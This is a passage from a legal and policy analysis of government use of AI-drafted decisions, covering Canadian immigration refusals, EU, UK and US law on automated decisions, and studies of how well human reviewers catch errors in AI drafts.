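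Later cases confirm that applicants need to point to a specific mistake. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews several of them. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Safarian*, the court set aside a refusal because its reasons, which were largely stock phrases, were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan, and the judge warned that a tool that shows officers a truncated view of an application may lead to unreasonable decisions.

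### What a court could examine

If Adé had gone to court, the judge could have compared her application with the refusal. The Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Vavilov* requires a decision to be justified in relation to the facts, and the central fact in this refusal was wrong. She would probably have won without proving what the software did. *Haghshenas* would even have helped her, because a machine's involvement does not make a bad decision more reasonable.

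Canada's refugee tribunal removed a man's refugee status after learning of his Hungarian conviction for harassment. It relied on a quotation from a Federal Court ruling that does not exist. Justice Angus Grant sent the case back on 3 November 2026 and called it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, and the man's lawyer suspects carelessness instead. Grant did not need to know where the quotation came from, because it answered the pivotal question in the case. He said that forgetting to cite a real ruling would have been inconsequential.

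Adé's job duties were also central to the case. Inventing a minor detail may not be enough to overturn a refusal, because the applicant has to show that the flaw is central or significant.

Omissions and plausible misreadings are harder to challenge. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), an Iranian woman wanted to study management in Canada and then run a production business. She had explained in detail how the course fitted her plans, but the officer could not see a "logical progression". Justice Battista of the Federal Court set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why her evidence was unconvincing.

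The applicants also asked the court, in cases where an officer used Chinook, to drop the long-standing presumption that the officer considered all the evidence. Battista refused. He reasoned that applicants can rebut the presumption from the written reasons alone, because whether those reasons analyze the relevant evidence shows whether the officer considered it.

That works when the officer writes the analysis, but a language model can discuss every document in the file whether or not the officer has opened any of them. As models write better, the reasons reveal less about what the officer read. Suppose the model had described Adé's research as "mainly administrative" and explained at length why it did not qualify. A judge might take this for the officer's own weighing of the evidence, which courts are reluctant to redo.

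Evidence from outside the reasons, such as the generated draft, the instruction to the model and the officer's edits, would then matter more, but it may not exist. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), Chinook stores no client information, which the department presents as a privacy measure. The applicants in *Mehrara* did not file a motion for Chinook's output because they believed there was nothing left to produce. Battista held that the court did not need the output in that case because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was enough. Karas and Asadi note that he also cautioned against systematically deleting such material.

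According to the commentary site Administrative Law Matters, *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology used in their cases. This seems too little for refusals with generated content. A department that keeps the officer's notes can also keep the draft he worked from.

Even a successful applicant usually gets only a new decision. The man in the harassment case lost his status in 2024 and now has to go through the tribunal again. No court has settled whether the right to reasons includes a right to have a human write them, a question raised in Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions*.

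### Does the federal directive cover drafting tools?

Canada has had rules for automated decisions since 2019, when the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before using a system that the directive covers. This questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, explanations and human involvement.

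The immigration department, IRCC, answers the assessment questions itself. It rated the effects of its software for sorting temporary visa applications as moderate and reversible at most. New Canadian Media reports that University of Toronto researchers compared this rating with thousands of posts by applicants, who described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers.

The directive covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it. *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes* (Zyfi, 2023) similarly defines a decision support system to include any technology "designed to directly support a human decision maker". A tool built to summarise applicants' work experience for officers should qualify under either wording. IRCC also says it assesses all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use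 AI.

A general chatbot is a harder case because IRCC describes its assistant as a productivity tool, and it was not designed to decide residence applications. But if an officer pastes in an employment letter and copies the chatbot's summary into a refusal, the chatbot has supported a decision. The department could still class this as an administrative task under its AI strategy, and then no assessment would examine how often the chatbot gets job duties wrong.

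Classifying tools by where their output ends up would be safer. If generated text can appear in the reasons for a refusal, the tool should need an assessment, whatever its designers intended. IRCC has not publicly identified the tool in Adé's case, so outsiders cannot check whether it was assessed.

### What disclosure made possible

Adé discovered the error because the letter listed specific duties. She would have known they were wrong even without the AI notice. If the department had written only that her experience did not meet the requirements, she might have assumed an officer had judged her research too harshly, and she would have had little to contest.

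Cassandra Fultz, an immigration practitioner quoted by New Canadian Media, says she routinely sees such vague refusals. The letters state that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay" but don't discuss the evidence. If a language model had misread one of these applications, the letter would not reveal the error.

IRCC now explains refusals in more detail. It has sent the officer's decision note with most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026, three months after Adé received her refusal, according to its *Explaining application refusals*. The department may remove sensitive passages from the note, and applicants who go to court can ask for the complete reasons.

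The AI notice gave Vukelic grounds to ask what the officer had seen, and it made the strange letter a reason to question the department's use of AI. Such a notice could also help applicants in court. In *Mehrara*, Battista held that the first court filing determines which documents are relevant, and the applicants had raised Chinook only later. An applicant who learns about the AI from the refusal letter can challenge its use from the start and ask for the generated text.

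IRCC could use the notices too, by pulling every refusal that carries one and comparing the stated facts with the files. It has not published how many such letters it has sent, so Adé's may be a rare accident, or similar errors may have stayed out of the news because they were less absurd.

All of this help came after the refusal. A short message before it, asking Adé to confirm that she wired control circuits for a living, would have exposed the error. Canadian law generally does not require officers to send one. As Brown noted in *Haghshenas*, visa officers need not give applicants a "running score" or advance notice of a refusal, although they may have to ask applicants about information they doubt is accurate. An officer who trusts a false summary has no such doubt, so this exception would not have helped Adé.

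## What the law requires when an official signs an AI draft

IRCC defended its refusal of Kémy Adé by saying that an officer had made the decision. In the EU and the UK, the rules on automated decisions mainly cover those a machine makes alone, so a human decision-maker can also take a case outside them. The US has no such general rule, but an official's signature still matters there because federal law requires civil servants to decide certain benefit claims.

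The warehouse worker's claim can serve as a test case in all three systems. A model reads his file and drafts a refusal stating that he never told anyone about the faulty brakes, although he wrote in his statement that he had reported them twice. The caseworker reads the draft without opening the file and approves the refusal after two minutes.

### EU: when the draft counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of unemployment pay. An agency may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits office can realistically rely only on legal authorisation,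 because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a caseworker's approval keeps a refusal from being "solely" automated only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider the relevant data, so approval by a caseworker who never opened the file would probably not be enough.

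The worker could also argue that the draft was itself the decision. This argument comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

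The judges disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Since lenders relied so strongly on the score, the judges held that calculating it was already an automated decision. Otherwise, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how the score was calculated.

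It is unclear whether this reasoning extends to a draft that an agency produces for its own staff. The judges stressed that three parties were involved. A welfare agency that runs its own model produces both the draft and the decision, so the applicant knows whom to ask. A court could therefore limit SCHUFA to outside scorers. But the judges also worried about evasion, and an agency could evade Article 22 by splitting an automated decision into a draft and a signature. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

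The worker would need evidence that caseworkers generally follow the model, which a single hasty approval does not show. If they sign 970 of every 1,000 refusals it proposes, his case looks much like OQ's. It would not help the agency much to argue that they sign because the drafts are right, since the judges considered how strongly lenders relied on the score, not how accurate it was.

A proposed outcome, like the one Nevada's tool produces, resembles a credit score more than an interview summary does. A summary may influence the caseworker, but it usually does not point to one answer that she then adopts in almost all cases. The Dutch risk score is harder to classify because it measured something about a parent but was used only to send the file to a caseworker.

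If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the refusal is unlawful unless a law authorised the automated decision. The applicant need not have objected beforehand, because the CJEU treats the article as a general prohibition. Even if a law authorises the decision, the applicant must be able to get a human to intervene, give his side and contest the result. He can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

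### EU: the AI Act and preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act also covers tools that only help a person decide. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and assess the reliability of the evidence.

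The Act exempts tools that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. The tool must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching, text processing and translation as examples of such tasks. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or economic situation.

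A search tool for country notes would probably be exempt, but the worker's draft refusal would not be, because it contains the assessment itself. It is less clear whether the interview summary would be exempt. A developer could call it text processing, but a summary that leaves out why a woman never went to the police can materially influence whether the caseworker believes her. An agency might argue for exemption by classing summaries as low-risk administrative work, as Canada's immigration department has done.

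Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Agencies must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these rules sets a minimum time for review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A warning about automation bias is easy to provide, but on its own it may not have helped the Los Angeles caseworkers, who hardly noticed how often their chatbot was wrong.

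The right to an explanation in Article 86 would help the worker more. If an agency bases a harmful decision on a high-risk system's output, the person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it would still apply if a caseworker signed the decision. If the worker learned that a model had drafted the sentence about the brakes, he would know where to look for the error.

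The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for benefits and migration systems as 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will presumably be delayed too. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, which could benefit an agency that introduces its tool before the rules start.

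### UK: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The rules now allow an agency to automate most significant decisions if it provides four safeguards: it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin. To automate one of these, an agency needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

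British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, so a fully automated refusal could be lawful, and the warehouse worker would get the four safeguards. If the official's two-minute approval counts as meaningful involvement, the worker does not get them, although he can still appeal. A careless approval could therefore leave him worse off than a fully automated refusal, unless he can show that the approval was careless.

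An asylum claim nearly always involves sensitive data, because it concerns persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. If a model drafted an asylum refusal and the caseworker was not meaningfully involved, the refusal itself could be unlawful. The Home Office's official tools do not draft refusals, but inspectors found signs that some staff had used chatbots for decision letters.

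The ICO, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). One chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an official is deciding, from human intervention, which happens afterwards. An agency therefore cannot excuse signing a draft without properly considering it on the grounds that the applicant may ask for a review later. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft guidance as requiring a reviewer with real authority, understanding and the power to override, so rubber-stamping does not count.

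The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about recruitment, refers to "consistent" involvement. This suggests that reviewing most cases carefully does not make up for spending two minutes on the worker's case.

Two minutes could be enough for an official who had held the hearing, but the caseworker in the example had only the draft, so her involvement was hardly meaningful. To prove that, the worker would need records of how long the caseworker spent and which documents she opened, and only the agency has them.

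He could also borrow the SCHUFA argument and call the draft the decision. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after Brexit, but they may consider it. The ICO also gives the word "decision" a broad meaning in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*

These answers could change. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO will use it in preparing a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also declare whether a certain kind of case has meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to settle whether approval by a caseworker who never opened the file is enough.

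### UK: duties that apply to any decision

British judges have developed further duties that apply whether or not a decision is automated. An official must consider the relevant evidence, make reasonable inquiries and follow a fair procedure. The worker can argue that the caseworker ignored his statement, and he does not need to prove anything about the software.

A court can also set aside a decision because of a mistake of fact if the mistake is verifiable, was not the applicant's fault and played a material part in the reasoning. The court can verify that the applicant's statement is in the file, even if his employer disputes that he reported the brakes.

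*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on the Home Office's interview summaries and policy search, is the most detailed attempt to apply these duties to real tools. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned it from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson and published it in March 2026. It is a legal argument based on public information and is not binding.

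Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the duty to consider everything material to an asylum claim falls on the caseworker herself, so it is not enough for a model to have processed the evidence. If she relies on a summary instead of the transcript, and the summary omits an important fact, she has probably breached this duty. But they accept that no issue arises if she properly considers all the source material.

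They also rely on the duty to make reasonable inquiries, which lawyers call the Tameside duty after a 1970s dispute about schools. They argue that before adopting the tools, the Home Office had to find out how often each was wrong, whether it made decisions worse, whether it was biased and whether there were good alternatives. One alternative they suggest is software that could index the transcript, so that a caseworker can find each mention of torture, but would not write any new text. The Home Office did run pilots, but specialists had removed the bad summaries, and the policy search pilot measured users' confidence instead of errors. A court would have to decide whether the pilots were good enough.

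The opinion's strongest conclusions are about fairness. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, and the applicant is well placed to correct a summary of her own words. The barristers conclude that she has a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on her claim, to know how it is using it, and to see the summary. They consider the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful".

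Some later accounts overstate this conclusion. Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the opinion found the tools themselves likely unlawful. Most of the opinion's other findings are about risks that depend on how caseworkers use the tools. The barristers did not think caseworkers appeared to be handing their decisions over to the software. They also thought an agency with proper safeguards could use AI without breaching the ban on returning people to torture.

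The barristers' data protection argument applies regardless of who made the decision. An inaccurate interview summary is inaccurate personal data, which people normally have the right to see and have corrected. The Home Office can refuse if complying would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot foresee how it would.

### The government's answer and the open questions

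The Home Office's main defence is still the rule that Norris cited in Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence. It gave a similar reason for not telling applicants about the summary. In a freedom of information reply that the opinion quotes, it described the summary as an extra aid and said that caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

If caseworkers follow this rule, the barristers' argument about relevant evidence fails by their own reasoning. The barristers complain that they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. The reply they quote weakens this complaint, although it was an answer to a member of the public, not an instruction to staff.

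Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with what the minister said, because a caseworker can read both and still miss a difference between them. They also report that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the principles in the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments that use AI. The barristers doubt that a court would enforce the Playbook as a whole, but expect judges to draw on it when deciding what is reasonable and fair.

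No court appears to have ruled on either tool. Judges would have to settle at least these points:

- how closely a caseworker must read the transcript, and who must prove that she did
- whether applicants are entitled to see the summary and correct it before the decision
- how much testing the Home Office had to do before it gave the tools to every caseworker
- whether the exemption for immigration control lets it withhold the summaries.

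Proof may be the hardest of these for applicants, because a refusal letter need not reveal what the caseworker read.

### US: due process and the official who decides

In the US, welfare recipients have the same constitutional protection whether or not a machine made the decision. The Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare payments count as property for this purpose and that officials must offer recipients a hearing before stopping the payments. Officials must give recipients notice with reasons and a chance to challenge the evidence. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision.

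*Goldberg* protects people who already receive benefits, and the Supreme Court has left open whether new applicants have the same constitutional right. But federal law guarantees a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim a state denies. The two-minute refusal might therefore survive a constitutional challenge if a proper hearing follows. Signing an AI draft just as hastily after the hearing would be harder to defend, and Nevada uses its tool at that stage.

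In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute about fees at livestock markets, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though human assistants may sift and analyse it first. A model's summary resembles the assistants' work, so the ruling does not forbid it, but an official who signs without considering the evidence does not meet the ruling's requirement. When the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the justices said that courts should not question an official about how he reached his decision. Someone challenging a decision on this ground would therefore have a good argument but might struggle to prove it.

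Judges use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. They consider the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. They weigh these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Here is how this could apply to the two-minute approval, using invented numbers. A state's model drafts 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If a two-minute check catches 20% of the errors, 80 wrongful refusals go out. If a 20-minute check catches 60%, 40 go out. The longer check takes 18 more minutes per case, or 300 hours in total, and prevents 40 wrongful refusals. That is 7.5 hours of staff time for each one, which seems reasonable to protect someone's income. But nobody can do this calculation without measuring what share of errors each check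 catches.

Ho and colleagues argue that *Mathews* already implies a duty to evaluate AI systems in benefits agencies, though courts have not made it explicit. They also argue that adopting AI without evaluating it is probably both contrary to procurement law and "arbitrary and capricious", the standard US courts use to overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions.

Lawsuits by a few applicants probably can't replace an evaluation before launch. In Michigan, an automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Evaluating a small sample of cases before launch could have caught an error rate that high.

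An agency could quote *Mathews* against the Stanford reading. The reversal rate on appeal in that case ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted, and the Court remarked that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. But the Court also held that the risk of error across cases generally should shape the procedure, and an agency that has never measured its errors does not know that risk. The Stanford reading is therefore plausible, but it is still a proposal.

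### US: the merit-staffing rule

Federal law also requires states to use merit staff to determine eligibility for unemployment insurance and SNAP. Merit staff are civil servants hired for their ability instead of their political loyalty. Ho and colleagues trace the requirement to the New Deal social programmes of the 1930s, when it was meant to keep decisions fair and free of politics.

Federal regulations require states to leave eligibility decisions to merit staff but also to outsource technology, so states cannot be sure how much of a decision software may prepare. States with a backlog may have to either miss the deadlines for decisions or break the staffing rule.

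The refusal in the warehouse worker's case satisfies the literal rule because a civil servant approved it, and it would have done so even if she had approved it in two seconds. Ho and colleagues want to reinterpret the rule for AI, and they see evaluation as a way to secure the qualities the law has long expected of merit staff. They base the duty to evaluate mainly on due process. If the staffing rule were also read to include that duty, a signature would no longer be enough, and the state would have to show how well its caseworkers decide with the tool. Federal regulators could adopt this reading in guidance or new rules.

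### US: federal guidance on high-impact AI

US federal agencies already have a similar duty under M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on their use of AI. The memorandum classes a system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or access to government services. A tool can still meet this definition, which is close to the reliance test in SCHUFA, when an official signs the decision.

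Under the memorandum, federal agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and give people a way to appeal. A senior official can waive some of these requirements. A tool that drafts refusals for federal asylum officers would probably be high-impact. If officers routinely approved its drafts in two minutes, the agency would find it harder to avoid that classification, because such quick approval suggests that the draft is the main basis for the decision. But the memorandum does not bind state agencies, so the warehouse worker could not rely on it in Nevada or Colorado.

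## Which forms of review protect applicants

Laws on automated decisions mostly require a person to be involved without specifying what that person must do before signing a draft. The agency decides whether the caseworker reads the file or the draft first, whether the draft shows where its facts came from, and whether the applicant sees the draft. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly in medicine, criminal justice and online content, and mostly on people who are not caseworkers.

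### Approving a finished draft

In the simplest design, the caseworker receives a finished draft and approves or edits it, as Nevada's referees do. This can save the most time, because she can skip the writing and much of the reading.

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review on 20 primary care doctors in 2025. Each doctor checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, Epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

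The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since they missed the error in a larger share of drafts than that, they must have edited some and left the error in. An agency can't treat edits as proof that a caseworker has found the mistakes. Nevada's referees may do better, because they have heard the witnesses and a ruling deserves more attention than a message.

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a much better result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, while a language model's errors usually read well.

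In Catalonia, officials confirm or modify each rating from RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. But officials also confirm low-risk ratings, which may be right much more often, so the two figures don't show how many bad ratings they accept.

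### Recording a judgment before the draft appears

If drafts anchor caseworkers' judgment, an obvious remedy is to make each caseworker record a provisional decision before seeing the draft. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think before they receive the machine's answer.

In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a rating, supposedly from an AI system, that matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the others afterwards.

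In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the rating too, and had to confirm or modify it. After that, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. After confirming or modifying its ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

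Of the 74 people who judged first in the first experiment, only 10 adopted the wrong rating, while 32 settled on "medium". A caseworker eventually has to grant or refuse the claim, but a similar loss of confidence might lead her to ask for more evidence, which would delay the applicant's claim rather than lead to a refusal.

Other results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, on pretrial release and on carbohydrates in food, in which people did better if they made their own judgment first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three cognitive forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's. An expert who estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 70%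 would typically end up near 50%. The experts moved further under time pressure, which caseworkers with a backlog also face.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors consulted an AI either before or after assessing a case themselves. The order made little difference overall, with average diagnostic scores of 85% for doctors who consulted the AI first and 82% for those who consulted it second, and the gap was not statistically significant. Doctors who saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being anchored by it usually helped. A caseworker who is more accurate than her tool has more to gain from judging a case before consulting it.

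A caseworker's provisional judgment gives an applicant little protection if the caseworker can quietly change it after reading the draft. A record of that judgment is more useful, because the agency could use it to send a case to a second person whenever the caseworker switches from granting to refusing after seeing the draft. Agudo and colleagues likewise want an outside auditor or committee to make the final decision when the person and the AI disagree.

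The main drawback is that the caseworker has to read the file before she gets any help. UK caseworkers must read the whole interview transcript anyway, so the only change for them would be reading it before they open the summary. A Nevada referee could take a minute at the end of the hearing to record her view, while she still remembers the testimony. This safeguard fails if a caseworker who is behind on her targets enters a guess to unlock the draft.

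### Letting the model check a finished decision

An agency can also have the caseworker decide first and then use the model to check her decision for mistakes. The model's output can't anchor her first decision, but a wrong objection can still lead her to change a correct one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when doctors consulted the AI after answering on their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

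The model in the trial had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers still seem to have influenced its analysis. Its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% where it had not. A model that reads the caseworker's refusal first may therefore produce reasons to support it. The agency can avoid this by having the model analyse the file in a separate session, without the caseworker's decision, and then comparing its result with the decision.

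False alarms are another weakness. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in the citations of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall, R). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct (precision, P), was only 55.0%:

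F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.55 and a recall of 0.844 give a precision of 0.55 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41. Roughly six in ten flags were false alarms, and a caseworker who keeps checking false alarms may start to dismiss every flag. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models should do better.

Liu and colleagues also found that limited access to legal databases made the systems perform worse. This is less of a problem when an agency checks citations of its own documents. A simple search might have caught the missing country note in the Moroccan woman's asylum refusal.

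### A simulation of AI review in food assistance

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what this kind of check could do for US food assistance. States will avoid the new charge for payment errors if they keep their error rate below 6%. Some already use preauthorisation review, in which an experienced colleague checks a caseworker's decision before any money goes out. These reviewers can't check everything, so the simulation compares ways of deciding what they look at. One is a risk score, which ranks whole cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Another is an AI flag, which points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages in the case system that don't match the pay stub.

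No language model read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded in fiscal 2024 and generated imaginary flags for them:

1. Separate the errors that should be visible in the file, such as mistyped wages, from those that are not, such as income from a job the household never reported.
2. Give each visible error an 80% chance of being flagged.
3. Add enough false flags that 80% of all flags point to a real error.
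4. Assume that the reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors she checks.

Without flags, the reviewer has to search for errors. In the simulation, she has 10 minutes for each part of a case, such as earned income, and a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in that part.

Suppose that 1,000 errors are visible in the files. The AI flags 800 of them and adds 200 false flags. The reviewer spends about 83 hours checking all 1,000 flags and corrects 640 errors. The state pays $30 an hour as its share of her cost, or about $4 per correction. If she searched without flags, and one in ten of the parts she checked contained an error (an invented figure), each correction would take 20 checks and cost $100.

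Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started at or above the 6% threshold. These are the results for the 27:

| Method | Brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk scores only | 25 |
| Both together | 26 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods work, using risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. AI flags alone are not enough in some states because they miss information the household didn't report.

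The sevenfold advantage depends heavily on how slow human checks are. Chohlas-Wood cites a case study in which experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes per case to check earned and unearned income, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for those two parts. Halving the simulated time to 5 minutes per part lowers the cost ratio to 3.5. Halving it again would match the case study. If checks that quick still caught half of the errors, the cost of using risk scores alone would halve and the cost of the combination would fall by at most half, so the ratio would be between about 1.75 and 3.5.

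False flags also affect the result, but the simulation doesn't vary their share separately. If only 40% of flags were real, as in the citation test, the reviewer would spend as much time per real error as if each flag took her 10 minutes. In the simulation with 10-minute flags, risk scores alone still cost 4.2 times as much as the combination. The combination's advantage could be smaller with more false flags, because the reviewer doesn't search flagged cases for other errors. The estimates also leave out the cost of building the AI system.

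The simulation does not measure wrongful denials, which do not count towards the payment error rate. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the results do not show whether such tools would reduce wrongful denials, and that false flags could delay benefits or lead to burdensome requests for documents.

A state could use the same kind of check on denials. Before a denial goes out, the model would search the file for anything that contradicts the stated reason, such as a pay stub listed as missing in the letter. The check could not catch a decisive fact that is absent from the file because the caseworker never asked about it.

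### Linking the draft to the file

A draft takes less effort to check if each statement links to the passage it came from. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The UK's interview summaries did not include such links in the pilot.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. Some of the AI's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether it gave links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

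| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, sources helped people resist its answer, but about two-thirds still got the question wrong. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers in these cases. People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that had one.

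A draft ruling with references is closest to an answer that comes with both an explanation and sources. People shown both resisted wrong answers only slightly more often than people shown neither. Sources worked best on their own, perhaps because people without an explanation had more reason to look for one. An agency could therefore show caseworkers the relevant passages before the model's account of them.

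A link can also lead to a passage that doesn't settle the point. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) includes a test in which eight people checked AI answers about police reports and other documents. One passage named an officer under "use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force. The participants said the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, but long ones were hard to interpret.

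Ordinary links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to find omissions in summaries of sworn testimony. A language model extracts facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers. It then compares them with the summary and lists each fact that is missing or only partly covered. For an asylum interview, such a list might include the applicant's reason for not complaining to the police.

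Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with users. If the model leaves a fact off the list, the caseworker gets no warning and may feel safer than she should. A long list could also take her nearly as long to check as the transcript.

### Arguments for and against each outcome

A model can help a caseworker without recommending an outcome. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an approach called evaluative AI, in which a system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. For the warehouse worker, the system would give the evidence that he had good reason to quit and the evidence that he did not.

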